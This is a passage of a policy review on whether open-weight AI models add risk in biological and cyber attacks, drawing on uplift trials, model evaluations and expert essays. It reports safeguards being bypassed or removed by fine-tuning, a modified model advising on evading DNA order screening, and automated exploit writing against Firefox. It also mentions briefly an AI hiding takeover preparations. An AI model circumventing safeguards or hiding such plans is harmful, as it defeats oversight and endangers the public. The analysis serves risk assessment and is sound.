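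The models alone often did even better, so some of this uplift may simply come from novices passing on a model's answers. This caveat matters less for a would-be attacker, who needs the answer but doesn't have to understand it. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that closed models are safe. Marginal risk in 2025 therefore depended heavily on the baseline. Models offered much more than a search engine, but an open model would have added little to closed models that already gave out this information.

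In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers had switched off the companies' safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, which made the trial more like the use of an open-weight model.

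Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). On growing cells, the task most people managed, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for that task, but often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

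This trial also had low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, the team combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with a slight hindrance or with more than a doubling, but they make a fourfold increase like the one Zhang's team found on the computer very unlikely. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

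| Trial | Participants | Task | Safeguards on the models | Effect of access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Planning an attack | On | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Written questions | Off for experts, on for students | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | On | 4.16 times as accurate |
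| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Classifiers off | About 1.4 times the success rate, uncertain |

These trials measured how much a language model helps people who already have internet access. None compared open-weight models with closed ones, so they cover only part of the marginal risk of publishing weights. The other part depends on how much more help an attacker can get from an open model than from a closed model with working safeguards.

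### Tests of open-weight models

OpenAI examined this second part before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers assumed that an attacker would fine-tune the model, and so fine-tuned it themselves. They trained gpt-oss with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, to make it as capable as they could.

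They then compared the result with closed and open models. It performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

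This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for, with an explicit baseline and no reliance on removable safeguards. But the company was evaluating its own product, and it used benchmark tasks without human participants. Small increases over existing open models can also add up over many releases. Comparing the model with o3 and with a fixed threshold partly guards against this, as long as the company doesn't raise the threshold.

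By 2026, open models had surpassed gpt-oss. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, a closed model from December 2025. GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in the two novice trials, so by mid-2026 anyone could probably download a model at least as capable as those. However, the rating comes from general benchmarks, not laboratory work.

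GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, so the answers may have been wrong or no better than a web search. The American models had their filters switched on, as they do for the public, so the result suggests that closed models' safeguards now make a real difference to ordinary users, despite what Zhang's participants reported a year earlier. The test also understates how far an open model can be misused, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place.

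The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, a developer of open models, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. They used either Beam or Kimi K3, an earlier open model, without knowing which they had. Reflection reports that the study was not statistically significant and included no laboratory work. Because participants could use only their assigned model, the trial also could not show whether either model was more useful than the internet. At most, it could show whether Beam added risk beyond that already posed by an existing open model.

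### Information and physical barriers

Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument allows for models being of some use to attackers. In the February 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that access to information might not be a major barrier to an attack and that stronger interventions might be possible at later stages. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers. But an attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. They propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. These measures help whether an attacker learned from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

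The history of terrorism is consistent with this. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. OpenAI found dangerous biological information easier to obtain online than it had expected, and inferred that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information.

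Critics reply that a model can also teach practical skill. In a test that Zhang's team cites, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well GPT-4o helps people with standard experimental tasks. So far, randomised studies suggest that models give novices modest help with practical work, much less than the scores on written questions would imply.

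According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Experts are more likely to gain speed and help with problems than entirely new abilities. No large laboratory trial has tested experts or people with basic training.

Another objection is that modest uplift does not mean modest risk when the worst outcome is a pandemic. If a pandemic would kill ten million people and a model raised the yearly chance of one by 0.01 percentage points, expected deaths would rise by 1,000 a year, although no uplift trial could detect so small a change in the risk. The example supports the distinction, but its numbers are invented. This weakens the objection, since similar arithmetic could justify restricting textbooks.

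The absence of attacks is weak evidence about whether models raise the risk, because large biological attacks were so rare before AI. If such an attack would otherwise happen once a century and models doubled that rate, the chance of three years without one would fall only from 97% to 94%. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, frontier developers and government AI institutes already treat a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern.

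Zhang's results count heavily against Kapoor and Narayanan's premise that models offer little beyond web search, at least for work on a computer. The laboratory trial supports their claim that practical skill remains a barrier, since about 95% of the novices with models failed to complete the core tasks. The barrier is not absolute, though, because five people completed the tasks with only the internet, and growing cells was easier for novices than the researchers had expected.

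The trials provide almost no evidence on the premise that matters most for policy, which is that controls on DNA and materials would stop an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials, so their trial did not test these controls. Some participants in the 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues received advice from the modified Llama 2 on avoiding the screening of DNA orders, so the effectiveness of these controls may depend partly on what models can do. The value of screening also does not settle whether developers should release weights, because a government can both screen orders and restrict the most dangerous models.

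## Open models that find and exploit software flaws, 2026

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. The two models they tried could recognise a flaw in one short function. In 2026, AI models began to find previously unknown flaws in major software and write exploits, code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

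On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Anthropic calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), an Anthropic publication by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues.

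The announcement revived arguments for restricting open weights. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered them the same week in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He estimated that a model with 8 trillion parameters, his rough guess for Mythos, would need about 100 high-end chips, costing about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could therefore run such a model than download it. He also conceded that the threat to computer systems was more tangible than earlier fears about open models, and that releases above some level of ability might become "morally grey". The cost argument soon became much weaker. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from deeplearning.ai, the open model that came closest to Mythos that summer had only 320 billion parameters.

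### Kapoor and Narayanan's essay of May 2026

In May, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he considers its dangers abnormal because new abilities can surprise even its developers. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary" rules that keep some products off the market.

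Kapoor and Narayanan treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. An intervention is more extraordinary if it is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of expected harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a milder remedy exists. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They don't reject every restriction. They place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and call export controls on chips a modest step.

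Kapoor and Narayanan object that stronger measures take great effort and don't last. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Export controls on chips, they argue, do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public when open models are "at most a few months" behind. To stop the spread, a government would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models, and it would probably need to extend its powers with each new technology. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop.

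Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restriction gains only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to build resilience. They cite automated bug-finding as a precedent. Fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws for years at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these tools, funded much of their development, and could use them more effectively than attackers could because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

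They also admit that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk" because they are poorly defended, and Glasswing is not enough to protect them. The essay calls for AI-assisted security testing at such institutions and for bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. But it describes the US government as bad at this kind of work, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas restricting a company can take a single executive decision.

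The precedent of fuzzers supports only part of the argument. A fuzzer finds an input that makes a program fail, but a skilled person must still work out whether and how to exploit the failure. A model that also writes the exploit does the harder part of the attacker's job. The essay may also undervalue a delay of a few months, since defenders in Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about that time. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that limiting access could help in the short run.

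In June the US government made the kind of intervention that Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues had warned about. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told White House officials on 12 June about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that applied to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both closed models because compliance was too complex. Four days later Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, an open model that the order did not affect.

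### GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and the capability lag

GLM-5.2 was still well short of Mythos. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI ran its own version of the test, so its scores are not strictly comparable with these, but a difference in set-up is unlikely to explain an increase from 21% to 54%.

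Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They themselves concluded that the model significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors but also benefits defenders. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in this conclusion, but the security firm Irregular also found the model unusually strong. In Irregular's simulations, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

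The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in this field, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

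In October, the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines several cybersecurity tests to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models of October. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

| Assessor | Open model | Closest closed model | Lag |
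|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August) | between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's figure does not mean that the gap widened after June. AISI counts from one release to the next, whereas Epoch appears to count back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Epoch's lag would be about five months if counted from release to release. The lag in general ability is somewhat shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model of early December, 93 days behind.

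### The six steps again

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues limited *threat identification* to detecting flaws and left writing malware for a separate analysis. Separating the two makes less sense when one model can do both. The attackers who gain most are probably criminals with moderate skill and a few thousand dollars, because intelligence services already have experts who write exploits.

*Existing risk* is substantial. Even without such models, researchers could already find many of the bugs that Mythos was finding, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). This reduces the added risk from an open model that finds flaws, though it has less bearing on the risk from one that exploits them. There is still no good estimate of the total harm from attacks that use newly found flaws, a gap that Kapoor and colleagues had criticised in other researchers' work.

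*Existing defences* vary a great deal. Epoch tested two of the best-defended programs in common use. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. The model used security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. An attacker could then have read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on them. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results probably overstate what a model could do against a well-run company, though they may be a fair guide to what it could do against a small hospital.

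The Firefox experiment is also the clearest evidence of marginal risk. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Ament and colleagues write that such attacks previously took considerable time and expertise, or special access to closed models. The $1,000 figure leaves out much of the work. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A first-time attacker would have to pay for some of that preparation, but could then repeat the attack cheaply.

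The comparison with closed models has changed most since 2024, when ChatGPT examined the faulty function as readily as Llama 2 did. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits. GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, and anyone who runs the model privately can remove them. It is also much better at writing exploits than earlier open models. It therefore adds capability relative to closed models, older tools and earlier open releases, the three comparisons NTIA uses, but this does not establish whether it has also added harm.

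On *ease of defence*, the same abilities help people who repair software. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Together with the Glasswing results, this strongly supports the prediction that AI would help defenders find flaws. But these are counts of flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. The Firefox result also shows that each published fix can reveal to attackers where to look, so repairing more flaws creates more opportunities for attack unless updates reach users faster. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may still be too slow.

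The last part of the framework is *uncertainty and assumptions*. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Defenders still have it, but the advantage lasts only months and belongs mainly to organisations approved by the developers of closed models. The researchers also assumed that defenders would invest in using those tools. Large software companies do, but Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons in their own essay to doubt that schools, hospitals and local governments will.

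Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues also assumed that the balance between offence and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Nobody has settled whether that is true, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. The 2024 conclusion that marginal risk is low may still be right for detection alone, where older tools were already strong and defenders have gained a great deal, but it is no longer sound for open models that also write exploits.

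### Attacks, "Black October" and Lambert's reassessment

Evidence of actual attacks with open models, as opposed to demonstrations by researchers, is thin. Earlier research found criminal services running on uncensored open models, but the most prominent AI-run intrusions do not clearly involve such models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) begins with the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, which used Claude, a closed model. It also cites reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Its account does not identify the model, so the case is not evidence against open weights.

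In late October, commentators called a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October". It included flaws in PHP and GitLab, two widely used pieces of software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, presents it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and cites a report that incident responders were under strain. A disclosure shows that someone found a flaw, often to fix it. Lambert does not link an open model to the disclosures or to the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance later that month.

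Lambert was reconsidering a claim he had made a few weeks earlier. He had written that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Existing trends in security incidents would have sped up, but without a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same ability threshold and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign that it had made a difference. He thought the people who had predicted crippling damage were about to be proved wrong.

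On 30 October he wrote that he still largely stood by this but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had expected a period of instability without predicting collapse. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure failing. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in a successful attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

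Lambert's comparison, even as revised, does not account for defenders' head start. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos to repair flaws for more than four months. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had it before any of those repairs, and it was somewhat stronger than GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is therefore weak evidence that an April release of Mythos would have been harmless, and it may be evidence that the delay prevented harm.

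### The dispute over restrictions

Many opponents of restrictions accept that cyber-capable open models are dangerous but argue that governments cannot stop them. In June, Tom Uren wrote in Lawfare that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He called trying to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to concentrate on securing public and private systems. Kapoor and Narayanan hold a similar position, though they leave more room for a temporary delay.

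Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asks which risks justify action before any harm appears. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its preparations, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. The essay argues that criminal hacking does not justify such early action, because it is already common and more of it would cause costly but limited damage. The distinction is useful, but a government that waits for the damage can restrict only later models.

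Commercial interests affect both sides. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned about open models with cyber skills near the state of the art. The deeplearning.ai article *when guardrails go wrong* accuses closed developers of lobbying to hamper competitors that have almost caught up. It also argues that open models make cyber defence easier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that developers could leave certain branches of science out of an open model's training data once models become dangerous enough in fields such as biology. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, agrees that this would be a strong protection and that the model would still be useful for other work, but he does not think open models are dangerous enough to need it yet. He considers leaks from closed companies the greater risk,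 because one employee with access could leak a model without the testing that precedes an open release.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That gave defenders some warning, but far less than the months Anthropic gave its partners, and Z.ai could no longer control who had access once it published the weights.

In late October, Ament and colleagues expected Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Based on early benchmark data, they thought the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they had tested on Firefox.
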